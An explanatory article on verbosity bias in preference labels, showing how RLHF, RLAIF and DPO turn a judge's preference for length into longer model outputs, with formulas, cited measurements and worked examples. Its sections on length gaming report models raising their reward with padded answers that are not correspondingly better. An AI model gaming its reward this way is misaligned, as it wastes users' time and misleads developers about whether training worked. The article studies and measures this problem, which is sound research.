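# Verbosity bias in AI preference labels and how training amplifies it

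## How preference labels train and rank language models

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer of two answers more than a stated standard warrants. The standard may be human labelers' choices or the equal quality of the two answers. The bias matters because developers train and rank language models largely by comparing pairs of answers, and another language model often does the comparing. A preference for length in those comparisons can pass into the model being trained and into the rankings developers use to judge whether the training worked.

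*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for research on learning from feedback, includes a typical pair of answers from one model, written before and after it was trained on preference labels. The prompt asks for the five most common causes of stress. The earlier answer lists work, money, relationships, health and family in 16 words. The later one is a numbered list of about 115 words. It adds a few details, such as tight deadlines, debt and lack of sleep, but every item also repeats that its subject can cause stress, which is already clear from the prompt. A judge would probably pick the longer answer, since both the paid crowdworkers in the study and the language models standing in for them preferred longer responses.

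A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. An LLM judge is a large language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to get a label from such a model. The prompt gives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2. The researchers take the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as its next token (a word or piece of a word) and rescale them to sum to one, which might give 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. The order of the answers can affect the result. When the answers were swapped, the smallest judge tested chose the same position in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This doesn't correct a bias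 toward longer answers, because swapping two answers doesn't change which one is longer.

### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to change how a model writes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied an early version to summaries of Reddit posts. They began with a model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They then sampled summaries of the same post from several sources and paid labelers to choose the better one in each pair. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

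The second step fits a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1, with $e \approx 2.718$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimizing the loss

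$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l)\,-\,r_\phi(x,y_w)}\Big)\Big]$$

in which $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model $r_\phi$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of labeled pairs, $y_w$ for the winning answer, $y_l$ for the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the set. The term in brackets is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded label. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum when the winner leads by a point and 1.31 when the loser does. The reason for a label appears nowhere in this formula. If longer answers win more often, points for length can lower the loss, whether the labelers valued the length itself or something that came with it.

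In the third step the model under training, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

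where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the probabilities it gives to all possible answers to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model. In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from its start: it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the policy itself produces, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. Many papers write $\beta$ or $\tau$ for it.

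According to Stiennon and colleagues, this KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its answers close to those the reward model learned from. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook under continuing revision, reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026. The penalty applies to every departure from the starting model and has no separate term for length.

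### Machine labels and direct optimization

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people in the first step with an LLM judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ with the probability that an LLM judge does. The later steps can stay the same. Lee and colleagues also tried a shorter route, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training and the rating serves as the reward.

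Developers use AI preference labels instead of human ones mostly because they are cheaper. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) estimate that a GPT-4 label costs about $0.05 and a human label $0.75, based on three minutes' work at $15 an hour. For labels on summaries, Lee and colleagues estimate $0.06 for AI and $0.67 for a human. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts a human label at $1 to more than $10 and an AI label at less than a cent.

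Labels from LLM judges are cheaper than human labels and, on average, agree with human majority votes about as often. In *AlpacaFarm*, the pool of LLM judges matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, while one additional person matched it 66% of the time. The two kinds of labels may contain different errors, though. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a bias toward length does not, because it pushes every label toward the longer response.

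Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the labels and does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. It is far too expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the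 same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

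Offline preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without sampling from the model being trained. The labels can come from people or from an LLM judge, and in both cases the model learns any bias they contain.

Developers also use labels to rank finished models. They give two models the same prompts, have a judge compare the answers, and report one model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. In *AlpacaFarm*, human labelers gave a small model trained with PPO a win rate of 55% against a fixed opponent, slightly above ChatGPT's 53%. *AlpacaFarm* attributes this surprising result to the judges' preference for longer responses, since ChatGPT had been told to stay under 1,000 characters. LLM judges in the same study gave the capped ChatGPT 61%, while ChatGPT without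 the cap reached 89% on AlpacaEval, a related benchmark with a slightly different LLM judge. Some of that 28-point difference may come from the change of judge, and the cap may have removed content as well as words.

### Three claims about length

The claim that LLM judges favor long answers can mean that they pick the longer answer more often than the shorter one, that they do so more than people do, or that they do so even when both are equally good. Each meaning needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

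Comparing the word counts of the answers a judge preferred and rejected is enough to show whether it prefers longer ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the two groups, whether the labels came from people or from GPT-3.5, though the paper warns against concluding that people are indifferent to length in general. Even when a judge does prefer longer answers, this doesn't prove that its judgment is flawed. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured the longer of two pieces of creative writing, but they note that the longer pieces may have been better.

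Comparing a model's verbosity bias with people's requires verdicts from both on the same pairs, sorted by whether the longer or the shorter answer was better, because an overall agreement rate can hide a difference between the two cases. Stiennon and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their reward models. They had people edit summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared each edit with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, both the labelers and the larger reward model preferred it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, the labelers preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

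Human choices are a debatable standard for an AI judge. Lambert suggests that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are judging quickly, and a judge that copied their choices perfectly would copy that impression too. Saito and colleagues accept this. They argue that the judge in RLAIF stands in for human labelers, so it only needs to reach the same verdicts, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful. That argument works if the aim is to save on labelers' wages, but if the aim is useful answers, a bias that people and the judge share is still a problem, and comparing their verdicts cannot reveal it. Hurried people may also undervalue thorough answers, in which case a judge that favors length more than they do could be the better judge.

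Testing the claim about equal quality therefore requires pairs of answers that really are equal in quality. An experimenter can pad an answer without adding information, or instruct labelers to account for length, as *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) did. Its labelers imagined that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and chose the one that used its budget better. When they judged summaries this way, length had no significant effect on quality. Padding gives tighter control but produces odd text, and the budget method depends on how well labelers can imagine the budgets. Padding may also fail to keep quality equal. If a reader's time counts, the padded answer is already worse, and a judge that calls the pair a tie has overrated it.

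Length is still relevant to quality. Saito and colleagues write that a judge should take verbosity into account, unlike gender or race, which a fair decision should ignore. Liu and colleagues give a preference pair in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence about checking the latest sources. The label favored GPT-4's answer, which was both longer and correct, so the label doesn't show whether length or correctness decided it.

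Stiennon and colleagues had the same difficulty separating length from quality in news summaries. On a seven-point scale, their labelers gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of an article and 5.54 to the site's own highlights, which were about a third shorter. A regression predicted that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so most of their advantage was associated with length. The researchers read the 20 cases in which labelers had favoured the three sentences most strongly. In 13 of them, the highlights had left out a key point of the article, so the labelers were right to reward the longer text for covering more.

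### Length gaming

Length and coverage are connected among answers that nobody has optimized for a score, but training a model to raise the score can break that connection. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well when it is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, which Lambert quotes, concerned statistical regularities that collapse when someone relies on them for control; *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 work by Hoskin. Length gaming is an example of the law, because a trained model raises its score by writing longer answers that are not correspondingly better. The long answer about stress is somewhat more informative than the short one, but hardly seven times as informative.

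Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Length best fits their causal variant, in which a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so optimizing the measure may not advance the goal. A writer with more to say writes a longer response, but lengthening a response doesn't by itself add content. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimizing the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Padding would be the weak form if readers can skip it and the strong form if it makes the answer hard to find.

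Researchers noticed early that preference training lengthens outputs. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries grew longer with training, and adjusting for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred them to human-written ones by about five points, to about 65%. In *AlpacaFarm*, average output grew from 278 characters before preference training to 637 after PPO. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but it capped outputs at 300 tokens, so it must mean characters.) Lee and colleagues' summaries grew from 132 characters to 161 under human labels and 164 under machine labels, which gives no sign that the machine labels had a stronger bias toward length. At equal length, their estimated win rates over the starting model fell from 73% to 61% for RLHF and from 71% to 59% for RLAIF, a loss of more than half the margin over 50% in each case.

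Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), who examined the growth in length in depth in *A Long Way to Go*, wrote that earlier work had "largely dismissed" it as an artifact of PPO. This is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who called length a confounding factor and published results adjusted for it. But they adjusted for length in the evaluation, after training. Lee and colleagues did the same, and wrote that a more principled approach would add a term to the training loss to keep the outputs of different policies at similar lengths.

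## How verbosity bias is measured, and which judges have it

The simplest way to test a judge for verbosity bias is to pad an answer and see whether the judge prefers it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using 23 answers with numbered lists from MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a five-item list became ten items. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

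GPT-4 appeared nearly immune to verbosity bias when tested with repeated lists, but that kind of padding is easy to spot. The test gives little evidence of how a judge compares two ordinary answers when one is longer, which is what developers need to know if they use the judge to label training data.

### Judges compared with people

Saito and colleagues tested ordinary answers in two experiments. In the first, Vicuna-7b, a small open model, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts: a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and the researchers recorded a draw unless it chose the same answer twice. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer on all three prompts, and almost always did when it was much longer. The relationship between length and preference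 had a different shape for each prompt, so it would be hard to correct the verdicts with a single adjustment for word count.

The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared two conversations with an assistant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared the same conversations and picked the more helpful assistant. Both usually agreed with the human choice when it was the longer option, but much less often when it was the shorter one.

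Neither experiment holds quality fixed. People in HH-RLHF also tended to favour longer answers, so the second experiment tests whether the judges favour them more than those people did. Saito and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this preference from training data with the same tendency, but they leave the cause open.

To put a number on the difference, they borrowed a standard from research on fairness, accuracy parity, under which a classifier should be equally accurate for two groups. Here the groups are the pairs in which people chose the longer answer and the pairs in which they chose the shorter. Verbosity bias is the gap between the judge's error rates, counting any disagreement with people as an error:

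$$V = P(\text{judge errs} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge errs} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

Suppose people compare 200 pairs of answers and choose the longer answer in 120 of them. The judge disagrees with 18 of those 120 choices (15%) and with 32 of the 80 where they chose the shorter one (40%). Its verbosity bias is the difference, 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, and it agrees with people on 75% of all pairs. A second judge could reach the same 75% with 30 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. Its error rate would be 25% in both groups, so its verbosity bias would be zero.

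A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and one that picks at random scores 0. A negative score means the judge prefers shorter answers. Saito and colleagues kept the sign because the direction of the bias can depend on the task. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 preferred short summaries when it graded them one at a time.

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A judge that copied people's choices on two thirds of the pairs and picked the longer answer on the rest would score about 0.33. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers was therefore substantial, even though it did well on the repeated lists.

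The researchers note that the metric doesn't account for the size of the length difference between answers. A judge could agree with people when the lengths differ greatly and disagree when they are close, yet score near zero if it did so equally in both groups. They recommend accompanying the score with a plot of agreement against length difference. Their HH-RLHF result also combines many prompts, so it can't show how the bias varies by prompt.

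### What noisy labels do to the score

The metric also treats every human label as correct, a weakness that Saito and colleagues don't discuss. In an invented example, not from their paper, the longer answer is truly better in 600 of 1,000 pairs. People mislabel 25% of the pairs at random, regardless of which answer is longer.

| | People choose the longer | People choose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
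| Longer answer truly better (600) | 450 | 150 |
| Shorter answer truly better (400) | 100 | 300 |
| Share of these labels that are wrong | 18.2% | 33.3% |

A perfect judge disagrees with people exactly when they are wrong. These disagreements count as errors on 33.3% of the pairs labeled "shorter" and 18.2% of those labeled "longer", so the judge scores 0.15 despite having no bias. The score would be zero if longer and shorter answers were better equally often, or if people made no mistakes.

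An error rate of 25% is plausible. If people erred that often on every pair, one additional person would match the majority vote of three 67% of the time, and *AlpacaFarm* reported 66%. If longer answers were truly better in 70% of pairs instead of 60%, the perfect judge would score 0.31, close to GPT-4's 0.328. Nobody knows the true share in HH-RLHF, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-4's score is bias.

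But noise can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. Adding random errors to the perfect judge's choices pulls its score toward zero, so a weaker judge with no bias should score lower than a stronger one. The comparison between the two models is therefore probably more trustworthy than either number alone. A second person's score, measured against the first person's labels in the same way, would be a fairer baseline than zero. In the example above, it would be about 0.08. HH-RLHF can't be used for this check because it has only one label per pair.

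### Length or information

A judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to what the extra words contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality that makes an answer win comparisons into two parts: desirability and information mass. Desirability covers traits such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how much the text adds given the prompt. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

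A late-2023 version of GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own answers with the originals, mostly on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. Answers pasted three times over won less than half of their comparisons. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. Answers written to be detailed won 65.83% of the time, compared with 15.96% for answers written to be concise. GPT-4 evidently favored answers with more material, but not answers made longer by repetition alone.

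More material isn't always more useful. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question is whether a tweet is offensive, and GPT-4 prefers a redundant answer several hundred words long. They consider this out of line with human preferences but attribute it to information mass too, so their measure apparently counts some redundant text as information.

AdapAlpaca corrects for length by comparing each answer with a reference that GPT-4 wrote in the same length band. There are five bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. With lengths matched, the win rate of the detailed answers fell from 65.83% to 55.36%, and that of the concise ones rose from 15.96% to 28.44%. About two thirds of the detailed answers' lead over 50% disappeared. But length and information rise together, so matching length also partly matches information. We can't tell from the drop how much of the lost lead came from information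 readers would have valued.

Without length matching, people gave the detailed answers a win rate of 61.61% and the concise ones 10.81%. The gap between the two styles was 51 points for people and 50 for GPT-4, so on this evidence GPT-4 favored length no more than people did. People judged the concise answers more harshly than GPT-4 did. This contrasts with the result from Saito and colleagues, who used an earlier GPT-4 and whole conversations instead of single answers. Both results can be true, because people and GPT-4 can have similar win rates overall and still disagree about individual pairs.

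Hu and colleagues also applied the correction to an open model, TÜLU 2 70B, before and after DPO. DPO made its answers about 45% longer and raised its win rate by 8.33 points against the usual references. Against length-matched references, the gain was still 6.96 points.

### Newer judges

All of these results concern judges from 2023. Two papers from 2026 test newer ones, and at first sight they disagree.

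In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in March and April 2026. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts on pairs of MT-Bench answers and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103, which means there was almost no linear relationship. They conclude that sensitivity to verbosity has fallen substantially and no longer needs to be a priority when validating judges with standard pairwise prompts. They caution that they tried only one prompt and one measure of the bias.

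Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, again used padding, in tests run between April and June 2025. Soumik instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to elaborate on 50 short answers without adding facts, and their average length rose from 64 words to 178. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter, so a judge that called every pair a tie would get zero. All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested.

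| Judge | Soumik, first version | Soumik, corrected | Norman and colleagues, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The last two columns measure different things. A clearly positive score on padded pairs shows a fault in the judge. The MT-Bench correlation is computed on ordinary answers, so it could be positive even for an accurate judge. Unlike Saito and colleagues' metric, neither statistic compares the judge's preference for longer answers with people's.

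The judges can recognize useful length. Soumik also cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete versions 88% to 100% of the time.

The first version of Soumik's paper reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. That analysis scored verdicts by position, assuming that the first answer shown was always the longer one, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expansion" was shorter than the original. The corrected version matches each verdict to the actual lengths, although some sentences in the paper still state the old conclusion.

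The 16 pairs in which the original answer was longer may also be inflating the corrected scores. For Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude, the correction moved the score by exactly 0.64, the most that recoding 16 of 50 pairs can do. If the verdicts stayed the same between versions, each of these judges chose the longer, original answer in all 16 pairs, which doesn't show a preference for padding. The remaining 34 pairs would then give scores of about +0.18 for Llama, +0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.65 for Claude. Soumik doesn't report these figures, but they follow from the two published sets of scores. They suggest that Claude had a fairly strong preference against padding, and that the other two had at most a mild preference for it, too small to distinguish from chance in 34 pairs.

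A similar coding problem could produce the near-zero correlations. Norman and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders. Suppose one answer is 100 words longer than the other and the judge prefers it both times. The verdict is "A" in the first order and "B" in the second, so the recorded difference in length, A minus B, must change from +100 to −100. If it stays at +100, the two verdicts cancel out, and a judge that always picks the longer answer gets a correlation of exactly zero. In describing their method, they don't explain how they matched lengths to verdicts in the swapped order, and they planned to release the code and data only on publication.

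The values are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction by chance. All 21 values are positive, and the largest is about half that size. They aren't independent results, because the judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, but the cancellation would produce a cluster this tight. Until someone checks the code, the correlations are weak evidence that newer judges have lost the bias.

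They also don't show what happens when a judge reasons before deciding. Norman and colleagues switched off or minimized built-in reasoning where they could. Soumik tried a prompt that required judges to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict. On the padded pairs, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06, and no other judge's score fell. The sample is small and includes the 16 odd pairs, but it gives no sign that reasoning removes the bias, and the direction of a judge's apparent bias may depend on the prompt. Norman and colleagues also tested only English text, and they warn against extending their findings to multimodal judges, which also assess images or other media.

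Formatting further complicates tests on ordinary answers, because longer answers tend to contain more headings and lists. Soumik showed five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% for two human annotators, one of whom was Soumik. Two annotators are too few to establish what people prefer, but a judge that strongly favors markdown could look biased toward length in any test that doesn't control for formatting.

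## How training turns a preference for length into longer answers

Preference training makes a model's answers longer when, among the answers it already writes, the longer ones tend to earn higher rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any bounded feature of an answer. This includes length, because developers cap the number of tokens.

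The proof starts from the optimal policy given earlier, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. The average of a feature $g$ under that policy is therefore the starting model's average of $g\,e^{r/\lambda}$, divided by $Z(x)$, which is itself the starting model's average of $e^{r/\lambda}$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ leaves a covariance:

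$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is how much training changes the feature's average. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have a larger $e^{r/\lambda}$. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$.) When $\lambda$ is large, the right side is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ roughly doubles the change.

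Neither the reward model's loss nor the identity depends on why longer answers score higher, so growth in length alone is not enough to tell whether the answers improved.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a starting model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Quality is unrelated to length, and among equally good answers the reward rises by 0.01 per token. An answer 50 tokens longer than an equally good rival therefore scores 0.5 points higher, which gives it a 62% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model.

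That preference is modest. The longer of two equally good answers drawn at random wins about 63% of the time. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and LLM judges 64%, though some of the longer answers were presumably also better.

The covariance between length and reward is 0.01 times the variance of length, 2,500. With a normal distribution and a reward that rises in a straight line, the mean length shifts by exactly

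$$\frac{0.01 \times 2500}{\lambda} = \frac{25}{\lambda}$$

The average answer grows by 50 tokens at $\lambda = 0.5$ and by 250 at $\lambda = 0.1$, where it ends up more than twice its original length. The KL penalty is active throughout but is too weak to prevent this, because the 250-token shift adds 2.5 points of reward and the penalty subtracts only 1.25.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. It also ignores any cap on length and assumes that the reward keeps rising at the same rate for answers far longer than those the judges compared. A 450-token answer is five standard deviations above the starting mean length, so the labels would include almost no answers that long.

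A model trained on preference pairs can learn the direction of a difference and extrapolate far beyond the examples, at least with a simple feature. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) used DPO to train a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone reduced the average to 4.4, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

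A reward model can also lengthen answers without the policy being trained further. In best-of-N sampling, the starting model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the average length in *AlpacaFarm* rose from 278 characters to 570. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching identity for this method. The change in the average of $g$ equals $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one.

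### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B models on three datasets to measure how much of the improvement from PPO came from length. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human labels. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels derived from upvotes. RLCD has conversations with two replies written by a language model, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

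| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Labels that favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
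| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. On WebGPT, rewards within bands hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands. On Stack, a larger share of the gain came within bands, partly because answers began close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

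On WebGPT and Stack, few trained answers fell in the same bands as the original answers, so the researchers repeated the measurement with a KL penalty three times as strong. The shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. These figures count useful detail and anything else that accompanies length as length, so they don't show that the extra text was worthless.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length. This reward peaked at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and fell as answers got shorter or longer than the target. The resulting models did about as well as ordinary PPO on all three datasets. On WebGPT, their answers averaged 118 tokens, while ordinary PPO's answers were almost twice as long and had a win rate two points higher.

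Some longer answers won less often than those from the length-only models. Choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave answers of 141 tokens on WebGPT and 117 on RLCD, which were longer than the length-only models' answers but had lower win rates. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also gave longer answers on those two datasets and lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which pushes the model to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

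The win rates came from the LLM judges of *AlpacaFarm*, which tend to prefer longer answers, so they show only that the learned rewards added little that these judges could detect. The models were also small by current standards and date from 2023, so the exact shares may not hold for newer ones.

### From a mild tilt to a strong correlation

The labels in all three datasets favored longer answers only mildly. In WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, the highest of the three datasets.

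Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how confidently each reward model separated the two answers in a pair during training. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. The pairs it separated confidently mostly fit the rule that longer answers win, and most of its confident mistakes came from following that rule. Length is easy to detect, so a limited set of easy pairs may have taught the model to rely on it.

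Balancing the data is the obvious remedy. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. The results varied widely:

- On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and they beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but so did most of what the reward model had learned. It predicted the labels with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing.
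- On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Answers shortened from 94 tokens to 82 and won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

The Stack result is persuasive because any preference the judges had for length worked against it. The RLCD result shows that equal counts don't guarantee a neutral reward.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found something similar with DPO in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They labeled new pairs using the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy, $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The policy had been trained on UltraFeedback, where winners and losers have nearly balanced lengths. When they sampled several new answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer. Pairing the extremes exaggerates the gap, but it wouldn't create one if the reward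 were unrelated to length.

As another remedy, Singhal and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer any answer written for a prompt over one written for a different prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without hurting accuracy. On WebGPT, PPO's answers shortened from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no loss in win rate. On Stack their length hardly changed, and on RLCD they grew from 94 to 112 tokens, so a weaker correlation didn't reliably produce shorter answers.

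Changing PPO itself helped less. The researchers tried penalizing length, leaving long answers out of the updates, rescaling the rewards and strengthening the KL penalty. Whenever training succeeded, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than with ordinary PPO. The length penalty kept the reward from rising at all on two of the three datasets.

The KL results also test the formula from the worked example, which predicts that tripling $\lambda$ cuts the growth in length to a third. Growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT and from 54 to 47 on Stack, but rose from 35 to 38 on RLCD. The covariance explains the direction of the change in length, but predicts its size poorly in runs that stop early or reach a length limit.

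### Whether AI labels make it worse

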